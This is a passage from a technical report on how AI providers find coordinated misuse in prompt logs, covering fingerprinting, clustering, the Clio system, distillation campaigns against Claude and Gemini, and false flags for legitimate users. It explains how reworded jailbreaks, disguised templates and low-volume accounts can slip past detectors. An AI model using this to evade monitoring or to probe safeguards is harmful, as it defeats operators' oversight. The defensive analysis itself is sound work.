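The paraphrase scores imply a false-match rate far too high for a log. Suppose the test had 1,000 paraphrased pairs and 1,000 unrelated pairs. A recall of 0.95 means 950 correct matches, and a precision of 0.92 means about 83 false ones, so BinaryShield matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a new prompt would almost certainly have a false match in a log of just 100 prompts. The operator would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. The test can't show how many more, because about a thousand unrelated pairs are too few to measure the very low false-match rates that a large log requires.

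The unrelated pairs were also easy to tell apart. A harder test would include innocent prompts that resemble attacks. A teacher might paste in a well-known jailbreak and ask why it works, or a developer might write a system prompt that says "never ignore the instructions above". Both would share a lot of wording and subject matter with real attacks. Gill and colleagues' results don't show how often BinaryShield would match such prompts to real attacks.

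Gill and colleagues also chose a separate distance threshold for each type of variant, picking the one that gave the best F1 on the same pairs they used to report results. For prompts with ten replaced words, the threshold was 276 of 768 bits. An operator has to choose one threshold before the attacks arrive, so the operator's results would probably be worse. They acknowledge that their thresholds may not suit other attacks or organisations.

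The edits were lighter than the numbers of replaced words can suggest. Jailbreak prompts often run to several hundred words, and replacing 20 words out of 400 changes one word in twenty, the same share as the single edit that turns prompt A into B. Prompt A has only eight words longer than four letters, too few to replace ten. The near-perfect scores are good evidence about long prompts with light edits, but short prompts would need their own test.

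GPT-4o wrote all the variants, and a person trying to get past a filter might rewrite a prompt quite differently. Gill and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases still resembled attacks. A detection setup that included Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter flagged 80.4% of 500 original attacks and 78.0% of their paraphrases. This suggests that GPT-4o hadn't weakened the attacks much, although it doesn't prove that the paraphrases would still work against a model.

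### How often semantic caches match the wrong question

Much like a fingerprint search, a semantic cache has to judge whether a new prompt is close enough to a stored one. Most caches compare full embeddings, so their errors show what the embedding gets wrong before any hashing.

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, ran 150,000 web-search queries through a cache with a fixed cosine threshold of 0.99. By the end, 1.7% of the queries had received a wrong answer, counting unmatched queries in the total. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, used the same threshold on 120,000 queries from the same benchmark and matched 8.6% of them. If the two runs are comparable, perhaps one match in five was wrong. The error rate also rose as the cache filled.

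Raising the threshold further would lose many correct matches. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, a human reviewer accepted the match between "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight", but its cosine similarity was only 0.89. Schroeder and colleagues found that the similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily on 45,000 classification prompts, and that the best threshold varied a lot from one stored prompt to another.

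Their own cache, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored prompt. It estimates the probability that a match with similarity *s* is correct as

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s* − *t*))),

where *t* is the similarity at which a match has an even chance of being correct and γ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. To learn *t* and γ, vCache sometimes asks the language model for a fresh answer and checks whether the stored one agrees with it. The less certain a match is, the more often it asks. In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, this kept errors below the limit that the user had set.

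An operator that monitors prompts could use this method, because its model produces a fresh answer to every prompt anyway. It would have to store the old answers as well as the fingerprints, which adds to the privacy risk. Many prompts would also never have enough close matches to learn from. Cui and colleagues found that vCache did not reuse a stored prompt's answer until that prompt had four such comparisons, and that between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved prompts with fewer.

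They also tested what happens when traffic changes. They tuned one threshold for all prompts on the first 10% of a stream, aiming for at most 1% wrong answers, then kept it fixed. The prompts arrived sorted by category, so the later ones differed from those used for tuning. The final error rate was between 11% and 13%. Real traffic rarely changes so abruptly, but a threshold tuned in a quiet month could fail similarly when students return or a new application launches.

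The labels used to score these tests are open to dispute. Cui and colleagues report that their human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark's labels for search queries, so the true error rates for those queries may be higher. They also had language models judge whether two chat prompts could share an answer. When they replaced a small judge with a larger, stricter one, the caches reused only 44–62% as many answers.

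High scores on labelled pairs can also give an operator too much confidence in a search of the full log. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested nine embedding models on 74,265 labelled pairs of sentences. They scored each model on the pairs alone, then on finding each query's closest match in the whole pool. The pool score is the average precision as the threshold loosens from matching no queries to matching all of them. The best model scored 0.83 on the pairs but 0.45 on the pool.

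Part of that drop comes from how Baral and colleagues measured it. Only 45% of the queries had a true match, so even a perfect model could score no more than 0.81 on the pool. They also counted a match as correct only if it was the sentence originally paired with the query, although the pool may have held other good paraphrases. Still, BinaryShield's F1 scores come from labelled pairs too, and an operator should expect lower precision when comparing each prompt with a whole log.

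A match that leads a cache to return the wrong answer can still be useful to an operator. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts that shared a structure but differed in their details, much as D differs from A. Every answer that the embedding-based cache GPTCache reused was wrong, but an operator counting the prompts from a harvesting script would want those matches.

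### Negation, opposites and swapped roles

Prompt E swaps the cause and effect in prompt A's question. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on changes of this kind by comparing an original sentence with a true paraphrase and with a version whose meaning had changed. The table shows how often a model placed the changed version at least as close to the original as it placed the paraphrase. Random guessing would give 50%.

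| Change in meaning | Changed version at least as close |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| A statement negated | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped (who did what to whom) | 20.8% |
| Information left out | 10.3% |
| A word replaced by a broader term | 8.7% |

The swapped roles are the nearest equivalent to E. For about one such sentence in five, no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the changed version. Of the models tested, sentence-t5-large did best on every type of change, so an operator can reduce these errors somewhat by choosing its model carefully.

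*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with headlines about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity. Human raters had scored two of the headlines as almost identical in meaning, but most of the general-purpose embedding models it compared did not place the second headline much closer to the first than they placed a negated version of the first.

In 2019, a team at Google released PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning because of word order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

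Fingerprints of wording are no better at this. If somebody inserts "not" into A, so that it reads "how not to test" the claim, the two versions share 16 of their 21 distinct three-word shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.76, higher than the 0.71 between A and its harmless edit B.

These errors do little harm when an operator is looking for a harvesting campaign. But in a search for known attacks, a missed negation could make a developer's safety instruction look like the attack it forbids.

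### Matching across languages

Gill and colleagues left attacks in other languages to future work. A wording fingerprint would miss a French translation of A for the same reason it misses C. Names, numbers and program code often stay the same in translation, so a prompt that is mostly code might still match.

Multilingual embedding models should do better. Researchers often test them by having them pick a sentence's translation out of a large pool, which shows whether the translation is the closest candidate. But an alarm requires the translation to fall within a fixed distance, and even the closest candidate could be too far away for a threshold chosen on English pairs. Operators should assume they are missing many translated prompts until they have measured those distances.

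### Using both kinds of fingerprint

Embeddings also beat hashing on documents. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues collected 27,210 historical newswire articles with 122,876 known duplicate pairs, many of them hard to match because of noise in the text. Neural methods clearly outperformed both hashing and counts of shared word sequences. One neural method compared 10 million articles within hours on a single graphics processor. Silcock and colleagues trained it to recognise duplicates, so an off-the-shelf embedding model might do less well. Their articles were also much longer than a typical prompt.

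Wording fingerprints are still useful. In Gill and colleagues' test, SimHash needed no neural network and did almost as well as BinaryShield on light edits. Wording and meaning fingerprints also make different mistakes. The table shows how the example prompts would probably compare with prompt A. The entries for meaning are predictions and would vary with the embedding model.

| Compared with A | Wording | Meaning | Likely reading |
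|---|---|---|---|
| B (one word changed) | Close | Close | A near-copy |
| C (paraphrase) | Far | Close | A paraphrase, or another question on the same topic |
| D (same template, new content) | Fairly close | Further away | A filled-in template |
| E (question reversed) | Fairly close | Close | Easily mistaken for a near-copy |

An operator that accepts a match from either fingerprint would catch B and C. The false matches add up, but the total stays small if both thresholds are strict. If each method wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 100 million, the combination wrongly matches at most two. Requiring both fingerprints to match would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss C and might still let E through. The reduction would also be smaller than multiplying the two error rates suggests, because prompts that share wording usually share a subject too.

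Keeping the two scores separate is probably better. An operator looking for templates could then focus on pairs like D, which have similar wording but different content, and one looking for reworded attacks could focus on pairs like C. Gill and colleagues compared the two kinds of fingerprint but didn't combine them, so their results don't show how much using both would help.

An operator could first group the plain repeats with a wording fingerprint, which takes less compute than an embedding, and then compute only one embedding for each group. *MONET* (2026) used a similar order on a large collection of images. It removed near-exact copies with an image hash, then used embeddings to find copies that had been cropped, flipped or recoloured. The hash alone couldn't find these reliably, because their hashes could differ as much as those of unrelated images.

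Neither fingerprint handles E correctly, so close matches need a further check. Counting word edits would keep B and reject E, but would also reject C, because a paraphrase changes nearly every word.

Another option is to compare specific details. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for questions about company data, tested on 200 queries. The cache should have reused a stored answer for 54 of them. The other 146 needed new answers, but all were similar enough to a stored question to pass the embedding test. After the designers added fixed rules based on the subject matter, the cache reused 47 of the 54 answers and made no false matches. Because only 146 queries tested for false matches, the true false-match rate could still be about 2%.

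An operator could write similar rules to compare the dates, quantities and negations in two prompts. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders for privacy would remove some of the details these rules need. Rules for general chat would also be harder to write than rules for one company's data.

A language model can judge the remaining pairs. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) proposes running this check in the background, because waiting for a verdict would slow replies. This suits monitoring, where an alarm can usually wait a few minutes. The judge will also make mistakes. If it wrongly approves a fraction ε of the pairs it sees, and approved pairs later account for a fraction *p* of traffic, the extra error rate is at most ε*p*. To limit the cost, the operator could have the judge read only a sample of pairs from each group already large enough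 to raise an alarm.

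## Finding templates and coordinated campaigns

An operator that can match pairs of prompts can then group the matches and look for groups that somebody produced according to a plan. This requires working out which text the prompts share and which matches belong together. The operator can then combine the result with data about the accounts that sent the prompts.

### Fixed templates and fixed content

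Systematic variation can take two opposite forms. A harvesting script keeps its template and changes the content, as in A and D. Someone probing a safeguard may instead keep one forbidden question and change the text around it, placing the question in a film script in one prompt and a list of exam questions in another. The operator needs to fingerprint the template to detect harvesting and the question to detect probing.

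A fingerprint of the whole prompt catches a template only if the template makes up much of the text. If two prompts share *t* shingles and each has *v* others, their Jaccard similarity is *t*/(*t* + 2*v*). A and D share 11 three-word shingles and have 7 others each, so their similarity is 0.44. If their 13-word opening came before questions of 100 words, the similarity would fall to 0.05. The fixed prompt in the Alibaba campaign may have been even harder to find this way, because Anthropic lists software engineering and other long tasks among the campaign's targets. If 5,000-word requests shared only a fixed 50-word prompt, their similarity would be below 0.01.

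Fingerprinting the system prompt separately can find a template's fixed text when it is in the system prompt, but the sender can put that text anywhere, so the operator needs fingerprints of smaller parts of the prompt. If someone splits a task into requests that share neither a template nor any content, these methods will find little similarity.

### Hashing segments

Cutting each prompt into blocks of 20 words doesn't work well, because one extra word at the start moves every later boundary. Winnowing, a method from plagiarism detection, lets the text itself determine which parts to keep:

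1. Hash every three-word shingle and list the hashes in the order of the text.
2. Slide a window of eight consecutive hashes along the list, and keep the smallest hash in each position of the window.
3. Store each kept hash once, with a reference to the prompt.

When two prompts share a run of ten words, they share eight consecutive shingles, which fill one window. Both prompts keep the smallest hash in that window, so they always have at least one stored hash in common, wherever the run appears in each prompt.

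Suppose somebody places A, unchanged, inside 500 words of other material. Jaccard similarity falls to 0.03, as before. But all 11 windows formed by A's 18 shingles reappear in the longer text, so winnowing selects every hash there that it selects from A alone, about three on average. Winnowing with this window keeps roughly two shingles in nine, so the longer text has about 115 stored hashes, which take 920 bytes at 8 bytes each.

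The same index also links A with D, because they begin with the same 13 words. The operator can distinguish the two patterns by checking the text around the matching segment. If the segment is always in the same place and the rest changes, it is probably a template. If a complete question appears within different text each time, the question is the fixed part.

Winnowing can't match A with its paraphrase C. To match them, the operator would have to compute an embedding for each sentence or short section, which takes more computation. Winnowing also matches ordinary phrases of ten words or more, such as the standard opening of a popular application's system prompt. The operator can ignore very common segments, but this risks discarding a campaign's template, just as ignoring common shingles does.

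### Separating the template from its slots

Engineers have a similar problem with software logs. A program may produce millions of lines such as "Connection from 10.0.0.5 closed after 30 seconds", in which only the address and the duration change. In a process called template mining, a log parser recovers the template, "Connection from [slot] closed after [slot] seconds", without seeing the program's code.

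Drain, a widely used log parser, groups lines by their number of words and then by their first few words. It compares each new line, position by position, with the templates already found in its group. If enough words match a template, the line joins it, and Drain turns any position where they differ into a slot. Otherwise the line starts a new template.

A and D show why this needs changing for prompts. Both have 20 words and the same opening, so they reach the same branch, and 13 of their 20 positions agree. But D has "rainfall" where A has "price changes", which shifts every later word by one place. Drain would turn the other seven positions into slots and lose the words "caused the" and "in", which both prompts contain. If D's slots held one more word, D would have a different length and Drain might never compare it with A.

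Spell, another log parser, uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order. For A and D, it has 16 words and gives this template:

"You are an expert analyst. Explain step by step how to test whether [slot] caused the [slot] in [slot]."

The standard algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the product of the two prompts' lengths. That product is 400 for two 20-word prompts and 4 million for two 2,000-word prompts, so the operator should use the algorithm only on prompts that a fingerprint search has already matched.

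Two prompts are not enough to identify a template reliably. If the operator aligned A with E, the reversed question, it would mistake "the fall in sales" for fixed wording. With a few hundred prompts, it can count a word as fixed only if it appears in the same aligned place in, say, 95% of them. A slot can still look fixed if the script works through its list in order and, for example, the first thousand prompts all ask about sales. The operator should therefore recompute the template as the group grows.

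The operator can then test new prompts by measuring containment, the share of the template's shingles that a prompt contains. D contains all 11 shingles from the 13-word opening, so its containment is 1, even though its Jaccard similarity with A is only 0.44. Longer slot values don't lower containment. The operator can also extract the slot values and study them separately.

Templates are easier to find in log lines than in prompts, because a program writes the fixed words of a log line identically every time. A harvesting script might have a language model reword its template for each request. Template mining would then find few fixed words, and the operator would have to group the prompts by meaning instead.

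### Linking matches into groups

The simplest way to group prompts is to link any two that match. A group, or connected component, consists of all the prompts one can reach from any member by following links. A computer finds these groups in a single pass by starting with each prompt in its own group and merging the groups of any two prompts that match.

The weakness is chaining. Suppose somebody changes A one word at a time until, after 20 changes, none of the original words are left. Each version has a similarity of at least 0.71 with the one before it, so a threshold of 0.7 links them all. The first and last prompts then belong to the same group even though they share no words.

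Chance matches can cause the same problem across a whole log. If two unrelated prompts match with probability *f*, each prompt in a log of *N* has about *Nf* false matches. Random-graph theory predicts that groups formed by such matches stay small while *Nf* is below 1. Above 1, one giant group forms, and the share of prompts in it, *S*, satisfies

*S* = 1 − e^(−*NfS*).

If *f* is one in a hundred million, a log of 100 million prompts is at this limit. In a log of 300 million, *Nf* is 3 and about 94% of the prompts would end up in one group.

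Large groups are even more likely to merge. Two unrelated campaigns of 10,000 prompts each have 100 million pairs between them, so with the same *f*, the chance of at least one false link is 63%. Lowering *f* to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces this to 1%. These figures assume false matches are independent. Real ones tend to cluster, but the calculation still shows that grouping needs a stricter threshold than finding a single match.

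Besides setting a strict threshold, the operator can require several links before merging two groups, or compare each new prompt with a typical member of the group. It can also use community detection, which divides a network where the links between its parts are sparse. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, applied this method to 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They linked the prompts by edit distance and found 131 communities. They also identified 28 user accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for over 100 days. Such gradual editing produces long chains, which an operator may want to keep together because each one records one person's progress. The prompts came from public forums and collections, so the study shows how jailbreaks spread and change, but not how well the grouping would work on a service's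 full traffic.

### Density-based clustering and k-means

Density-based clustering breaks thin chains by linking only prompts that have enough close neighbours. In DBSCAN, the standard version, the operator chooses a distance *r* and a minimum count *m*, and a prompt is a core point if at least *m* prompts, including itself, lie within *r* of it. DBSCAN links core points that are within *r* of each other, adds any other prompts within *r* of a core point, and leaves the rest ungrouped.

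In the chain of one-word edits, each prompt has only two or so close neighbours. With *m* set to 10, none is a core point, so DBSCAN does not group the chain into a cluster. If the sender had submitted ten near-identical copies of every step, DBSCAN would cluster the whole chain. A single pair of *r* and *m* also has to suit the whole log, even though a tight harvesting template and a loose set of paraphrases have very different densities. HDBSCAN, a later version, examines groups at many distances and keeps those that persist as the distance changes.

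In k-means, the operator chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts with *k* points in the embedding space as centres. It assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means avoids chaining because it assigns prompts by their distance to a centre rather than to another prompt. But it puts every prompt in a cluster, including prompts that resemble no others.

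This makes small campaigns hard to see. If the operator divides 100 million prompts into 10,000 clusters, each has 10,000 prompts on average, and a campaign of 500 would make up 5% of a typical cluster. K-means is therefore better for surveying what a service's users do, while density-based clustering is better for picking out repeated prompts from mostly unrelated traffic. An operator could also use k-means to divide the log into manageable parts, then look for dense groups within each.

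### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a large-scale system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with Claude. It uses k-means, but on summaries instead of the original text:

1. A language model describes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task that the user requested.
2. The system computes an embedding of each description and groups the embeddings by k-means.
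3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

Which prompts count as similar depends on what the description includes. If it gives the task as "test whether one event caused another", all five example prompts would probably fall into one cluster. If it gives the subject, D would go into an agriculture cluster and the others into a sales cluster. Summarising also removes much of the wrapping text, which helps to match fixed content in changing wrappers but could hide a distinctive template.

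The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, which is easier than recognising a campaign within a topic. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at the same rate 100 million conversations a day would cost nearly $49,000 a day. An operator with that much traffic would probably run such a system on a sample, or on traffic that a cheaper fingerprint search had already picked out.

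When Anthropic studies general usage, Clio discards clusters with few accounts or conversations to protect privacy. For safety investigations it keeps them, and authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together.
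- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with a lot of traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after staff reviewed them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed. A wording fingerprint would probably have caught the role-play case most easily, because the structure was identical each time. The keyword case shows the value of comparing meaning.

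The cases don't show how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't automatically act against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone, partly because a cluster can include users who have done nothing wrong. Clio also can't find an isolated extreme case of misuse, and k-means may put unusual conversations in clusters that fit them poorly.

### Measuring a cluster

Cluster size is the easiest measure, but a popular homework question can produce a larger cluster than a harvesting script. Cluster growth is often more informative, since a template that goes from zero to 50,000 prompts in a day needs an explanation. Clio's map can colour clusters by size, growth rate or safety-classifier score.

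The count of accounts should reflect how evenly they share the work. If account *i* sent a fraction *p*ᵢ of the prompts, the effective number of accounts is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ². If 100 accounts each send 1% of the prompts, the effective number is 100. If one account sends about 90% and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is only about 1.2. The operator might then investigate the busy account first and treat the others as possible chance matches.

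Timing can show whether accounts are coordinated. Suppose two accounts are each active in 40 of the 720 hours in a month. If those hours were random, the accounts would both be active in about 2 of them. An overlap of 38 hours would be very unlikely by chance. People in the same time zone keep similar hours, though, so the operator needs a baseline that accounts for this. If each account's 40 hours were drawn at random from the same 200 working hours, the expected overlap would be 8 hours.

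The variety of slot values is the number of different values divided by the number of prompts. A harvesting script should score close to 1, because repeating a question adds little training data. If 300 students each send one prompt from the same 12 homework problems, the score is 0.04. The table shows how four kinds of cluster might compare, but an operator would need to check these expectations against its own traffic.

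| Cluster | Accounts | Timing | Slot values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting campaign | Many, apparently unrelated | Steady or synchronised | Nearly all different |
| Homework problems | Many, unrelated | Peak before a deadline | A few, often repeated |
| A company's reporting tool | Few, with one owner | Regular schedule | Much the same list each time |
| A widely shared jailbreak | Many, unrelated | Spreads over days or weeks | Different for each user |

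A popular coding tool can look just like a harvesting campaign if its users connect it to their own accounts, because the tool adds the same system prompt to every request while the accounts and the content vary.

Comparing two ratings of the same cluster can also show what a filter misses. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had sometimes missed a whole type of request. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An operator could make the same comparison for groups of matching prompts. If a filter blocks a third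 of the prompts from one template and passes the rest, somebody may be learning how to get past it.

### Combining text with account data

Each measure changes the odds that a cluster is a campaign. Suppose one cluster in 10,000 is a campaign, very high slot variety is 20 times as common among campaigns as among other clusters, and shared payment details are 500 times as common. If the two signs are independent, the odds that a cluster with both is a campaign are about 20 × 500 / 10,000, or 1 to 1.

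The three signs are not independent and could appear together for an innocent reason, since a company's accounts may well share a payment card, run on the same schedule and use the same template. Evidence that the accounts are hiding their connection better distinguishes a coordinated campaign from ordinary company use. According to Anthropic, nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made their traffic seem to come from home connections.

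Linking accounts can also cause chaining. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies. In a separate case, one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. An operator that merged every account sharing a card, an address or a template could combine several companies' campaigns with the traffic of ordinary customers of the same reseller. Grouping the prompts first, then looking at the accounts behind each group, would make it easier to keep the campaigns and customers separate.

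### Evidence from real campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One sign was the "expert data analyst" prompt on which prompt A is modelled. Tens of thousands of variations of it came from hundreds of accounts, and all of them targeted the same narrow capability. Each account could have sent as few as a hundred or so, which wouldn't stand out in its history.

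Text was only part of the evidence. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, common payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the load across them. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, so its campaign was harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch quickly, but a large group of apparently unrelated accounts switching together is worth examining.

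The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini models write out their full reasoning. The attack included an instruction to write the reasoning in the same language as the user's input. The breadth of the questions suggested to Google that the attackers were trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across many kinds of task. Here the instruction was the template, and the questions were the slot values. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time but doesn't describe the method.

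The later campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026 differed greatly in how much each account sent. The last column shows the average per account. The Zhipu average is accurate only if all the exchanges counted came from the 273 accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | 6 |
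| Xiaomi, replayed user sessions | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | 860 |

No single limit on an account's volume would have caught all four campaigns without also catching many ordinary users. Text fingerprints would probably have worked best on the Alibaba campaign, because it used a fixed prompt. Zhipu's campaign may also have had a recognisable template, since it sent captured reasoning back to Claude to clean up for training.

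The Moonshot case is much harder. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own Kimi model, but the company was forwarding their requests to Claude. Real people wrote the requests, so the wording would have varied as much as ordinary traffic, and each account sent only about six a day. If Moonshot's software added text to the requests, that text might have linked them. Otherwise the operator would have had to rely on account and network data. Proxy services make this harder by mixing traffic. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers.

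### The claimed effect of later defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, but describes the evidence as early. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

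The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three defences. Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that data, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Only the last clearly depends on recognising the same actor across many requests, so the reduction could come mostly from protecting the reasoning itself, with grouping of prompts or accounts contributing little.

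KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, lists repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the pace of requests as signs that accounts are linked in a campaign. It reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins. Two hours at the Alibaba campaign's peak rate would still allow about 250,000 exchanges, more than in the whole DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February.

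Nobody outside the company has audited the 90 to 99% figure, as KultureGeek points out. It also covers only Anthropic's platform, so it can't show whether distillers moved to another provider. An operator can count only the extraction it recognises, so any such estimate would miss a campaign that looks like ordinary traffic, making the reduction seem larger than it was.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's protected reasoning. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its earlier safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with its newer ones. These rates measure how well the model and its safeguards resist extraction, and are little evidence of how well OpenAI can link the accounts in a campaign. OpenAI lists investigations of coordinated attempts as a separate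 part of its approach.

None of these descriptions mentions locality-sensitive hashing. Anthropic's February description refers to "behavioral fingerprinting systems" without explaining how they compute a fingerprint, and the term could cover timing or network data as easily as text. The campaigns show that related prompts can arrive through thousands of accounts, but not that the hashes described earlier would find them. An operator with a log from a known campaign could test this by hiding the account data, grouping the prompts using only these hashes, and counting how many of the banned accounts end up in the same groups and how many legitimate accounts are grouped with them.

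## Legitimate users who are flagged, and what it costs them

A search for similar prompts finds legitimate users as well as abuse campaigns, because a lot of ordinary work involves sending nearly the same prompt repeatedly. Abuse is rare, so even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can flag more legitimate prompts than abusive ones. A wrongly flagged user may lose one answer or the whole account, depending on how the operator responds.

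### Who sends similar prompts innocently

Much of the repetition comes from software. An online shop that uses a model to write product descriptions sends the same instructions each time and changes only the product details. If it processes its whole catalogue overnight, it may send 20,000 such prompts within a few hours. These prompts form a sudden cluster with a fixed template and nearly all different slot values, much like the cluster a harvesting script would produce.

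Programs also resend requests that have timed out, usually unchanged. Retries after a refusal are harder to interpret, because someone probing a safeguard may also repeat a refused prompt. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model, and customers can name up to three models to try in turn. If a customer follows this advice, one refused prompt may run four times in quick succession.

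Labelling the retries would avoid this confusion. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a token that Anthropic attaches to some refusals so that the customer pays less for the retry. The customer has to use it within five minutes and keep the system prompt, messages and tools identical. A monitoring system could treat a request with such a token as a retry, and a reworded attempt would not qualify because its messages would differ.

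AI agents work through a task in many steps and normally resend the whole conversation at each one. The eleventh request therefore repeats all of the tenth, and if every step adds 200 words, their Jaccard similarity is about 10/11, or 0.91. A 50-step task produces 50 requests, most of them close matches for the one before, even though a person gave only one instruction. Fingerprinting the latest message separately removes many of these matches.

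Legitimate users also send the same prompts as one another. Students paste in the same assignment, and a prompt that becomes popular online can arrive from thousands of unrelated accounts on the same day. Copies of a popular prompt are often exact, so an analyst can sometimes find the original with a web search.

Benchmark runs are probably the hardest legitimate use to tell from harvesting. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a company choosing a model may send all of them to several models in an afternoon. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the hallmarks of a distillation attack as massive volume in specific areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that maps directly to training needs. A run of 10,000 maths questions with the same instructions has the first two, and may well have the third, since questions that test a skill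 are also useful for teaching it.

Fairness audits use systematic variation. To test whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their names, a researcher writes one application and changes only the name. With 50 names, 20 occupations and 10 versions of the application, the audit takes 10,000 prompts. In a 40-word prompt, changing a one-word name in the middle leaves a Jaccard similarity of about 0.85. The researcher can't reword each prompt to make the set look less repetitive, because a difference in the answers could then come from the wording instead of the name.

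Safety researchers have a similar problem. A researcher who tests a refusal with hundreds of slightly different prompts sends the same text as someone trying to get past it, and the two may differ only in who they are or how they later use the results.

### How repetitive ordinary traffic is

Exact matching marked about 6% of the WildChat prompts as duplicates, while the locality-sensitive method marked about 31%. If that 31% includes all the exact copies, about four in five of the prompts in it were similar to another prompt but not identical. An operator therefore can't avoid flagging innocent repetition just by excluding exact repeats. If its traffic were as repetitive as WildChat, an alarm that fired on a single match would flag about 3 million of every 10 million prompts.

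The share could be higher for a service whose prompts come mainly from other companies' programs, because programs fill in templates while people mostly type. It would also be higher in a log much larger than the 13,197 prompts in the WildChat comparison.

The match rate for search queries in Cui and colleagues' cache test was lower, at 8.6%, but their threshold was very strict. The difference therefore doesn't show that search queries repeat less than chat prompts do. Even at that rate, 10 million queries would produce 860,000 matches.

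These rates count prompts with at least one match, but most alarm rules require many matches. An operator would learn more by counting the legitimate accounts with at least 100 matching prompts in a week, and those with at least 10,000, and checking what those accounts are doing. The results will differ between a chat app and a programming interface, and between term time and the holidays. Without this check, an operator could have the same problem as Khilar, whose test on real chats raised more than ten times as many false alarms as he had allowed for.

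### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one request in 10,000 is abusive, and a detector flags 90% of abusive requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. An operator that receives 10 million requests a day gets 1,000 abusive requests, of which the detector flags 900. It also gets 9,999,000 legitimate requests, of which the detector flags 9,999. Only about 8% of the 10,899 flags are correct.

More generally, let *a* be the share of requests that are abusive, *q* the share of abusive requests that the detector flags, and *e* the share of legitimate requests that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

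*aq* / (*aq* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

The table keeps *q* at 90% and varies the other two.

| Abusive requests | Correct flags if *e* is 0.1% | Correct flags if *e* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
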